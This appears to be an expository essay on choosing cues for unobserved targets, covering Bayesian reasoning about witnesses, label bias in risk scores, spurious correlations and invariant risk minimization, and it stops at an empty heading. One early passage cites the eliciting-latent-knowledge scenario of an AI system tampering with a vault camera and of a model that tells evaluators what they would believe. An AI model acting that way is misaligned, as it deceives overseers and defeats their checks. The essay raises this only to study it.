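# Which proxies a model is entitled to rely on when the target is never observed

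## The problem of inferring what nobody can observe

People often ask AI models about things that nobody can observe, such as whether an old testimony is true, how ill a patient really is, or whether a prisoner would offend again after release. A model can only infer the property in question, called the target, from observable features that tend to accompany it, called cues. Statisticians, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have all proposed rules about which cues a model may rely on. Their rules conflict, and nobody can find out later which rule worked, because the target is never observed.

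Suppose a flood struck a small town long ago and two witnesses left accounts of it. One wrote that the bridge had already fallen when the water came, and the other wrote that the water brought it down. No other record of the bridge survives. Someone gives both accounts to a language model and asks which to believe. The model could use several cues. One witness may have been right more often about other matters. Other townspeople may repeat one of the versions, either because they saw the same thing or because they heard the story. The accounts differ in how detailed and confident they are, and one comes first on the page. The witnesses also belonged to different social groups, which the model may associate with honesty or dishonesty.

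Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a juror in much the same position, who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other about a crime. The juror did not see the crime and has no reliable opinion about it, but can still ask whether each witness was there and how well each could see. Goldman mainly examines how a layperson should choose between rival experts, and he lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, interests and biases, and past record. Most of these also apply to the flood, as does the accompanying warning that a well-coached witness can appear better informed through polish alone.

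A reader can judge a proof without considering who wrote it, because the reader can check each line. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) calls this verification and contrasts it with testimony, where the reader cannot inspect the matter and the speaker's expertise and motives are themselves evidence. In the conversations the paper examines, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed both attending to the source and ignoring it, without stating when each is appropriate. Only testimony is available about the flood, so the model has to consider the witnesses' expertise and motives.

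### Who can see the target

Whether a variable is observable depends on the observer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a variable latent for a party that has no direct access to it when making a decision. Their running example is a model that answers questions about the weather from written reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. If someone asks about the temperature, the developers can compare the model's answer with the measurement and reward the model if it is correct. Ordinary feedback can work here because the overseer (the person or system that trains, scores or checks the model) observes the target.

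Sometimes only the model has information about the target. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while the owner watches through a camera. The system might carry out a plan that tampers with the camera, so that the picture looks fine after the diamond has gone. To predict that picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The difficulty is getting this information out without producing an evaluation simulator, a model that answers with whatever its evaluator would believe.

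Whether there was a flood is like whether the sun was shining. No instrument in the example records sunshine, so it is latent for both the developers and the model. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model can use them to guess whether the sun was shining. But the developers cannot reward a good guess, because their feedback cannot depend directly on something they do not observe. Likewise, nobody observes the bridge or what a prisoner who stays in prison would have done outside.

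An unobserved target can become observable later. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and as Friedl and colleagues recount, it remained latent until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846 and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Goldman uses changes of this sort to explain how a layperson can know an expert's past record. Few people can judge an astronomer's forecast of a distant eclipse when it is made, but anyone can check it on the day. The truth about the bridge will never become observable in this way. If the model uses a witness's good record, that record comes from other matters on which the truth did come out, and using it requires assuming that the witness was about as reliable on this one.

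### Cue, proxy label and target

Developers who cannot obtain the target usually train and score a model on a proxy label, an observed outcome or judgment that stands in for the target. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write X for the cues, Y for the proxy label and Y* for the target. In their examples, the cost of care stands in for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and a supervisor's review for job performance. Cues and proxy labels are both proxies in the everyday sense, but a cue goes into the model as evidence, while a proxy label is the answer developers use to score the model. Arrests can serve as either, with past arrests as a cue to whether someone will offend and a future arrest as the proxy label for offending.

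Developers usually test a model by its accuracy on held-out data, meaning cases they kept back from training. This test is incomplete if the held-out labels are also proxies. Guerdan and colleagues divide the work into a measurement step, which links the proxy label to the target, Y*, and a prediction step, which links the cues to the measurement step's output. Held-out data can test only the prediction step, because no past data contain Y*. The measurement step therefore rests on assumptions that developers often leave unstated.

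In the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues recommend, one imagines a model that predicts the proxy label perfectly and asks what worries remain. If the police arrest only half of the people who reoffend, a model that predicts arrests perfectly has a held-out accuracy of 100% but still misses half of the reoffenders. For the flood, the proxy label might be the verdict of historians who have read the same accounts. If these historians tend to believe confident witnesses, a model that also favors confident witnesses will agree with them on new cases, and it will score just as high even if such witnesses are usually wrong.

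One response is to stop scoring the answers and measure what changes them. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 scenarios with conflicting reports and assigned no correct answer when nothing in the scenario resolved the conflict. They changed one cue at a time, for instance by swapping the two sources' past records, and measured how much the model's choices changed. This shows which cues a model follows, but not which it should follow, a question that probability theory partly answers.

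### How much a cue is worth

A past event either happened or did not, but we can still give it a probability between 0 and 1 if probability means a degree of belief based on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains that most scholars who apply probability to trials use the term this way. In this sense, 80% is a sensible answer to the question of whether the bridge had fallen.

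The strength of a cue is then its likelihood ratio: the probability of observing the cue if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of observing it if the hypothesis is false. The rule for using it is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Let H be the hypothesis that the bridge had already fallen, and suppose a witness is right 80% of the time whether or not H is true. The witness reports H with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false, a ratio of 4. If H and its denial start out equally likely, the report brings the odds of H to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If H starts at 10%, the same report raises it to only about 31%.

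A second witness who contradicts the first lowers the odds of H just as an agreeing witness would raise them. If the prior odds are even and both witnesses have the same record, the odds return to even. If the witness for H has been right 90% of the time and the opposing witness 80%, the odds of H are 9 to 4, a probability of 69%.

Now suppose that a second witness, also right 80% of the time, agrees with the first. If the two are independent, so that nothing but the truth about the bridge links their reports, the ratios multiply. The odds become 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. Goldman shows what happens without independence. Write X for the first witness's report of H and Y for the second's. The probability calculus gives:

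combined ratio = P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

If the second witness copied the first, Y was certain to follow X whether or not H was true, so the quotient for Y is 1 divided by 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman adds that a follower who repeats the first witness only 40% of the time still contributes nothing, as long as the rate is the same whether the story is true or false. Agreement adds weight only if the second witness was more likely to agree with a true story than with a false one. Someone who saw the bridge independently meets this condition, and someone who tested the first account before accepting it may meet it too.

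The copied report and the independent report can look exactly alike. The second report justifies moving from 80% to 94% only if it is independent, so a reader who cannot find out how it was produced has to judge how likely independence is. A reader who thinks copying and independence equally likely should end up at odds of 6 to 1, or 86%.

Courts have made mistakes when inferring guilt that they could not observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1960s robbery trial in Los Angeles in which a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of six features of the suspects, including a beard (1 in 10) and a moustache (1 in 4), to get 1 in 12 million. Multiplying them requires the features to be independent, but men with beards often have moustaches. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968. In a British case, a paediatrician squared the chance of one cot death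 in a family like Sally Clark's, 1 in 8,543, to get 1 in 73 million for two, although genes or surroundings may make such deaths run in a family. An appeal court also overturned Clark's conviction for murdering her two sons.

Some language models make a similar mistake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked models whether claims about invented people were true or false. When the prompt contained no reports, the models accepted almost none of the claims. Two locally run models accepted far more falsehoods with three reports than with one, and a note that the copies shared a single source did not help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) did take such notes into account. But the experimenters supplied the information about sources, so the result doesn't show whether a model can work out on its own which reports are independent.

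### What makes a correlation spurious

Any cue with a likelihood ratio other than 1 is evidence, even the order of the accounts on the page if archivists tended to file the better witness's account first. Machine-learning researchers call cues that they do not want a model to use "spurious correlations". In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because another factor produced both of the correlated variables. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also gives this definition, but mainly applies the term to "non-essential features" of an input, such as the background of a photograph, whose link with the label tends to change from one setting to another.

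In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) studied what machine learning researchers mean by "spurious correlation". They searched an index of scientific papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and retrieved 713 papers. From a random sample of 200 they kept 49 relevant ones, added 16 that are often cited, and developed a coding scheme from a close reading of these 65. They then screened the remaining 513 papers and coded 222 of them. Of the 287 papers coded in total, only 12, or 4%, used a causal definition. Most of the rest relied on one or more of four "pragmatic frames", Bell and Wang's term for reasons to object to a correlation based on its practical effects.

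Their example is a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token appears in the corner of the image, and its position differs slightly between hospitals. Each frame leads to a different objection to the model.

| Frame | Complaint about the X-ray model | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
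| Generalizability | The token will mislead it at a new hospital | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | The token has nothing to do with the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | A wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | No doctor would diagnose in this way | 53 | 18% |

The shares overlap because a paper can invoke several frames. They also reflect how researchers justify their work in writing, often in passing, so the 4% does not mean that everyone else rejects the causal definition. The survey does establish that the word "spurious" covers several different objections, and Bell and Wang argue that each needs a further decision before anyone can apply it. No correlation holds in every conceivable setting, so a researcher who cares about generalizability has to choose which settings matter. Relevance depends on a prior description of the task. An appeal to human-likeness needs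 a stable account of how people judge, and is awkward for developers who want a model to outperform people. Harm can arise even from a real correlation, since messages that mention minority groups contain abuse more often than others, but a filter that exploits this will penalise innocent messages about those groups.

Returning to the statistical definition would not settle which cues to use either. Bell and Wang give the example of tides. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. (The relationship is not linear, because the largest tides come at both full and new moon.) A model predicting tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well. The best cue in the flood case, a witness's accuracy on other occasions, has the same structure. It does not cause the account of the bridge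 to be accurate, but good eyesight and honesty contribute to both. A rule against all non-causal correlations would therefore exclude the witness's track record as well as the metal token.

There are six competing views of what a better rule would be. The most permissive allows any cue that improves prediction. Many scholars favour this "kitchen sink" approach for risk scores, but *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that it often fails under label bias, when the model learns to predict a proxy for the true outcome. A second view allows a cue only if its relation to the target is stable across settings. A third, causal view accepts or rejects a cue according to how it came to be connected to the target. The fourth, from psychology and the social sciences, is that a measure must first be shown to capture the intended concept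 and not a neighbouring one, and *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) turns this requirement into a statistical test. The fifth, from law and the theory of knowledge, requires evidence that depends on the particular case, so facts about witnesses of a certain type are not enough to discredit an individual witness. The sixth is the moral view that some cues, perhaps including a witness's social group, are wrong to use even when they are accurate.

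## The view that any predictive cue may be used

The most permissive view rests on an old rule that a judgment of probability should take account of all the evidence one has. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this the "Requirement of Total Evidence", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* cites a 1950 work for his statement of it. The rule excludes no cues. If a fact changes the probability of the target, a reasoner who leaves it out gives a less informed answer than the evidence allows.

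Justifying this rule is harder than it looks. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts a puzzle that the Polish logician published in 1931. Someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and lays it face down. The probability that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3 in 13. An observer then notices a mark on the back, and knows that only 1 in 5 of the marked cards are face cards. Both probabilities are correct given the evidence behind them, so the puzzle is why the observer should base a bet on 1 in 5 rather than 3 in 13.

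The best-known answer is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, although Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had reached similar results earlier. Another of Hosiasson's examples illustrates it. A photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town to take pictures that need fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 if the weather is fine and −6 if it rains, and that the two are equally likely. Going is then worth 2 on average, and staying at home is worth 0. Suppose also that a free forecast is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. After a forecast of fine weather, the trip is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 on average. After a forecast of rain, the photographer stays at home. Fine weather is forecast half the time, so the average value rises from 2 to 3.4.

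The forecast cannot make the photographer's decision worse on average, because the photographer could always ignore it and go anyway. Good proved this for any set of options and any free observation. He added that consulting evidence one already has is also a free observation, so the theorem covers Carnap's rule too. Torsell explains that the theorem assumes an agent who has coherent preferences, assigns a definite probability to each possibility, and maximizes expected value. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not carry over to agents whose probabilities are imprecise, such as "somewhere between 30% and 60%". This exception matters for targets nobody observes, because the evidence may support only a range.

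If we score predictions by squared error, the best prediction is the average value of the target among all cases with the same cues. An extra cue divides these cases into smaller groups, each with its own average. The error falls if these averages differ and otherwise stays the same.

This view underlies the "kitchen sink" approach to risk scores. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite Richard Berk's book on risk assessment in criminal justice and Charles Manski's work on race in clinical prediction as examples. Proponents expect a model to use the informative features and discard the rest, and they see no need to ask whether a feature causes the outcome.

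### When the label is a proxy

The argument so far is about predicting the target itself. A model that learns from a proxy label predicts the proxy label, and the guarantee carries over only under a further condition. Suppose that the proxy label Y is the target Y* plus an error S:

Y = Y* + S

and that S is independent of all the cues. A bathroom scale that reads a little high or low at random, whoever stands on it, produces errors of this kind. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that more information is then never harmful. The average error is the same in every group, so the ideal prediction of the proxy label is the ideal prediction of the target plus a constant. A cue that improves one prediction improves the other by the same amount.

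Label bias occurs when the proxy label is systematically further from the target for some kinds of people than for others. Arrest is a clear example. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same. Another study used mobile phone movements to estimate how often drivers were speeding, and found that the rate of speeding tickets still differed between neighbourhoods after adjusting for this. Guerdan and colleagues also list decisions that change the outcome a model is meant to predict, such as medical treatments, as a source of such errors.

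### How a useful cue can do harm

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a small artificial world to show what label bias does to the kitchen-sink argument. Each person has a level of criminal behaviour and a number of arrests in two periods, past and future, and lives in a neighbourhood with more or less policing. The equations are:

behaviour = β × neighbourhood + other causes

arrests = α × neighbourhood + γ × behaviour + chance

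A fourth number, δ, is the covariance between the other causes of past and future behaviour, and represents how much behaviour persists over time. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average.

Let β be 0, so that neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, and let α, γ and δ all be 0.4. A simple model predicts future arrests from past arrests alone, and a complex model also uses neighbourhood. The table below shows the mean squared errors calculated from the equations. For comparison, it includes a model that predicts the average for everyone and an ideal model that learns from behaviour itself, which no developer could train.

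| Prediction | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learns from arrests, uses past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Learns from arrests, uses past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Learns from behaviour, uses past arrests and neighbourhood | 1.01 | 0.97 |

Including neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting behaviour. The complex model predicts behaviour less accurately than giving everyone the same prediction would. A developer who tested all four on held-out arrest data would choose the complex model and rank the ideal one last.

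If police make an arrest for half of all offences in a heavily policed area and a quarter in a lightly policed one, four arrests stand for about eight offences in the first area and sixteen in the second. Of two people with four arrests each, the one from the heavily policed area has probably offended less and, since behaviour persists, will probably offend less in future. Statisticians call the arrest record a collider, a variable with two causes, which here are neighbourhood and behaviour. Among people with the same value of a collider, more of one cause usually means less of the other. Neighbourhood and behaviour can therefore be unrelated in the whole population but negatively related among people with equal records.

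The complex model makes the opposite inference. Suppose two people both have past arrests one standard deviation above average, but policing is one standard deviation above average where the first lives and one below where the second lives. The complex model scores the first at 0.45 and the second at −0.29, while their expected future behaviour is 0.11 and 0.27 respectively. The model correctly predicts that the first person is more likely to be arrested, but anyone who reads the score as a measure of dangerousness will rank the two in the wrong order.

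Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let X be the cues already in use and Z the extra cue, and write Ŷ(X) and Ŷ(X,Z) for the ideal predictions of the proxy label without and with Z. Theorem 1 gives the change in squared error on the target when Z is added:

E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y*)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y*)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X,Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y* | X)]

The two variance terms together equal the improvement in predicting the proxy label, which is never negative. This same amount is added to the error on the target. That error falls only if the covariance term outweighs it, which requires the richer prediction to rise and fall with the target among people with the same X. In the arrest example, the improvement on arrests is 0.115. The covariance is about −0.024, which adds another 0.047, so the error on behaviour grows by 0.162.

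A corollary of the theorem gives a test for a single cue when the prediction is linear in that cue. Developers should drop the cue if, given the other features, its correlation with the target is zero or has the opposite sign from its correlation with the proxy label. In the example, given past arrests, neighbourhood has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and of −αγδ, or −0.064, with future behaviour.

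This test catches only the worst cases. For linear models, the theorem implies that a cue helps only if its ideal weight for predicting the target has the same sign as its weight for predicting the proxy label and is more than half as large. In the arrest example, the signs agree once β exceeds about 0.09, but adding neighbourhood still does harm until β reaches about 0.38, when neighbourhood affects behaviour nearly as strongly as it affects arrests.

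### The sign that nobody can observe

Anyone with the data can calculate how a cue correlates with the proxy label, but not how it correlates with the target, because nobody observes the target. Two imaginary counties illustrate why this matters. County A is the world just described, where neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour and a direct effect of 0.4 on arrests. In county B, neighbourhood has an effect of 0.5 on behaviour and a direct effect of 0.2 on arrests. γ and δ are 0.4 in both counties. The total effect of neighbourhood on arrests is also 0.4 in both, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. All the other correlations between neighbourhood, past arrests and future arrests are identical too.

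A developer would therefore get the same simple model and the same complex model in both counties. Adding neighbourhood raises the error on behaviour from 0.98 to 1.14 in county A but lowers it from 0.89 to 0.74 in county B. The developer could not work out which county this is from any number of arrest records, so they would have to rely on an assumption about crime and policing to decide whether to use neighbourhood.

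Zanger-Tishler and colleagues met this problem in their first case study, which used 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted future arrests from age and the number of past arrests. Their complex model also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The arrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate future offending, and they gave each person this probability of committing another offence:

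logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρ × heavily policed district)

Here logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, and ρ is the assumed relation between district and offending among people of the same age and record. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% probability of offending again if the latest arrest was outside a heavily policed district. If the arrest was inside such a district, the probability is 31% when ρ is −0.5 and 55% when ρ is 0.5. The researchers then measured how often each model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. The simple model did better when ρ was negative, and the complex model when ρ was sufficiently positive. Because the researchers chose the values of ρ, the study cannot show its real value, but developers can use the method to find out how much their choice of cues depends on their assumptions.

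### Whether to blame the label or the cue

A defender of the permissive view can reply that none of this is a reason to exclude the cue. The developers trained the model to predict arrests, and it did. If they want to predict something else, they should change the label.

A well-known case of label bias supports this reply. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much patients' care would cost rather than how ill they were, and at any given risk score Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost on average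 $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care.

The algorithm was biased even though race was not among its cues. Changing the label did much more to reduce the bias than excluding race had. The researchers trained new models on the same cues and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of this group were Black, and the group had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% of the group were Black, and the group had 14.8% of all such conditions.

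When no better label is available, the choice of cues matters. In their second case study, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic version of these health records released by Obermeyer's team and kept future spending as the label. Their complex model had 150 predictors, including past spending, race, sex and age. Their simple model had only the 128 that described current health. They judged each model by how many of the patients it selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simple model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size. A count of chronic diseases is also a proxy for need, and may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but it is much closer to need than spending is.

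The defender can also keep both the cue and the label, and model the gap between the label and the target. The bottom row of the arrest table shows that neighbourhood carries information about behaviour. The ideal model gives it a small negative weight, which lowers the error from 0.974 to 0.970. Good's theorem still holds, because the harm came from weighting the cue to predict arrests rather than behaviour.

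In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) tried to recover the right weight without observing behaviour. They treated behaviour as a latent variable, modelled how behaviour and policing produce arrests, and inferred behaviour from the arrest records. In Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' simulated world, this method beat both the simple and the complex model at every value of β they tried, and nearly matched a model trained on behaviour itself.

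But arrest records determine only the sum α + βγ, not β or γ separately, which is why counties A and B look the same. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore had to supply strong assumptions about β and γ. They centred these on the true values, which they knew because the data were simulated. When they used wrong values, accuracy fell, and a wrong β also brought back errors that depended on neighbourhood. They concede that these assumptions can't be tested for real crime. Surveys in which people report their own offences may help, but they are also proxies.

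Their method did better on diabetes, where a diagnosis is the proxy label and the disease is the target. Published estimates suggest that 29% of Americans with diabetes who lack health insurance are undiagnosed, against 16% of those with insurance. The researchers assumed that uninsured people must be sicker before they get a diagnosis, and used these percentages to set how much sicker. They checked the predictions against measured blood sugar. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and including insurance status made this worse for the uninsured. The corrected model also used insurance status, but came close to the true rates in both groups. The main benefit was better risk estimates for each group, since overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%.

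The reply therefore works for diabetes because people had tested enough blood to learn how diagnoses go wrong. Nobody has a comparable sample for offending, so a developer relies on a belief about crime, stated or not, whether they include neighbourhood or leave it out. Even if that belief is correct, the law may restrict the use of a cue that is a protected trait.

In the flood case, the permissive view allows the model to use anything about the two witnesses that changes the probability that the bridge had already fallen, including the order of their accounts and their social groups. But if the model learned how much weight to give these cues from historians' verdicts, the view justifies those weights only if the historians' mistakes are unrelated to the cues.

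## The view that a cue must hold steady across settings

A stricter view than the permissive one allows a model to rely on a cue only if the cue has the same relation to the target in every environment where the model might be used. An environment can be a hospital, a year, a country or any other source of data.

The usual illustration is a classifier that sorts photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so it can score well by detecting green but then fail on a cow on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that the training data can reveal the problem. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% of those in another, the link between grass and cows varies, but cows have the same shape in both. Developers usually shuffle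 data from different sources together before training, which destroys the information about how the sources differ.

Stability matters even more when nobody observes the target, because no outcome will ever reveal that a cue has failed in a new setting.

### Testing every set of cues

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. It relies on a property of causes. Given all of a target's direct causes, the distribution of the target stays the same whatever happens to the other variables, as long as nothing interferes with the target itself. Effects of the target and incomplete lists of causes need not have this property. The procedure has four steps:

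1. Measure the cues and the target in at least two environments.
2. For every possible set of cues, including the empty set, fit a regression that predicts the target.
3. Discard the set if the coefficients or the spread of the errors differ between environments.
4. Return only the cues that belong to every surviving set.

Suppose the target is how high a river rises. The cues are rainfall, which causes the rise, and the number of insurance claims for water damage, which results from it. Two provinces differ in how much it rains and in how many residents have insurance. The same rainfall raises the river by the same amount in both, so the set containing only rainfall passes. The empty set fails because the river rises higher on average in the wetter province. Any set that includes claims fails too, because the same number of claims indicates a higher river where fewer people have insurance.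 Since only the rainfall set passes, the procedure returns rainfall.

If the provinces differ only in insurance, the river rises equally high in both and the empty set also survives. No cue belongs to both surviving sets, so the procedure returns no cues. It also returns none if all the data come from one environment.

In exchange for this caution, the procedure guarantees with at least 95% probability that its answer contains only direct causes, provided each test wrongly discards a stable set at most 5% of the time. This follows because the full set of direct causes survives its own test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it survives, any cue that belongs to every surviving set must be a direct cause.

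The guarantee depends on the environments. If one province has a dam, the same rainfall raises the river by a different amount there, and the assumption that nothing interferes with the target is false. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, because the parts are alike. Peters and colleagues allow splitting the data by a variable that the target does not affect, such as one that precedes it in time. The number of cue sets to test doubles with each extra cue, so 20 cues require over a million tests.

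### Learning stable features

Photographs pose a further difficulty, because a single pixel isn't a meaningful cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), in which the model learns its own features. Let Φ be the function that computes features from the input, w the classifier that turns features into a prediction, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to solve:

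minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

For the usual measures of error, this constraint means that cases with the same features must have the same average target in every environment. (Invariance can also help to recover latent variables, and Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, show that it need not be causal to do so.)

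The problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ gives the prediction directly, and w is a dummy number that multiplies it. The gradient measures how fast the error would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly. It is zero in an environment if no small rescaling would improve the predictions there. λ sets how much accuracy to give up for stability. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training on the pooled data, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM).

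### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Next they coloured each image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swapped the colour at random in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

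Colour is the better cue during training, when it is right 80% or 90% of the time depending on the environment, but it is right only 10% of the time in the test. A model that relies on colour alone would need to be 80% confident in one training environment and 90% confident in the other. No single level of confidence suits both, so it incurs a penalty. A model that relies on shape can be 75% confident in every environment.

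| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of a model that had no access to colour, although its training did not specify which cue was unreliable. Its accuracy in the training environments was almost 17 points lower than that of ordinary training. The experimenters chose a test in which the link between colour and label reversed. If colour had stayed 80% or 90% reliable, ordinary training would have been more accurate, so the benefit of requiring a stable cue depends on how likely such a reversal is.

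### How the method fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that IRM often fails to find the stable cues. It studied data with invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best predictor based on invariant features alone only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Photographs from ten countries could rule out at most nine features of the background. With ten or more, some weighted combination of them happens to have the same relation to the label in all ten countries. That combination satisfies the constraint and lowers the error, so IRM's optimal predictor includes it.

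For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training data and all features elsewhere. It differs from the ideal predictor on so few training cases that the difference barely affects the penalty. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a predictor produced by ordinary training, and if the correlations reverse, its accuracy falls almost to zero. The construction proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it.

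The practical version has its own defect, which Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) demonstrated in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* by reducing the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In their example, shape predicts the label wrongly 10% of the time in every environment, while colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. They coded the labels as −1 and 1 and measured half the squared error, so always predicting 0 gives an error of 0.5. In the test environment, exact IRM had an error of 0.18, ordinary training 0.28, and the practical version 0.38.

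The practical form of IRM relied on colour more than ordinary training did. When shape indicated 1 and colour indicated −1, exact IRM ignored the colour and predicted 0.8, ordinary training predicted about 0.45, and practical IRM predicted about 0.29. Practical IRM requires only that rescaling all the predictions by the same factor would not help. A predictor can meet this condition even if the same prediction corresponds to different averages in different environments. Kamath and colleagues proved that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments.

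### Benchmarks with observed labels

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) posed a broader challenge. Domain generalization is the task of learning from several environments, or domains, and predicting in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed, which included nine algorithms (IRM among them) and seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 neural networks. Ordinary training, when carefully tuned, matched or beat the published methods. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on the kind of image left out of training, against 84.5% for the best earlier result.

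They traced much of the confusion to how hyperparameters such as λ were chosen. Researchers have no labels from the new environment when they choose these values, and some earlier papers did not explain how they did it, so the values may have been tuned on the test data. Any legitimate method of choosing them needs an assumption about how the new environment resembles the old ones.

Results for IRM in work from 2025 and 2026 are much the same. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 81.1% for IRM, 83.8% for ordinary training and 87.3% for the best method, which divides the work among specialised subnetworks. Some newer methods therefore beat ordinary training, but the comparison omits ERM++, a better-tuned version of it. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 finding that ERM++ beat all recent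 methods on DomainBed.

Image benchmarks may also be a poor test of the stability view. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* explains that a single rule typically gives the best label in every domain. For example, a picture of a horse should be labeled "horse" whether it is a photograph or a sketch. Pooling the data then creates no conflict for a special method to resolve. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and that large pretrained models may already have been trained on the images. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that large gaps in performance remain on natural shifts, such as those between sources of satellite images or tissue slides.

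*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a similar gap in classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect malicious prompts. For a classifier built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the gap associated with leaving a whole dataset out of training was 8.4 percentage points. Seven standard remedies changed the results on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the part of the activity that identifies the dataset, which suggests that the same part also helps to detect malicious prompts. If so, removing whatever varies between settings can also remove information the classifier needs.

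### Using unstable cues safely

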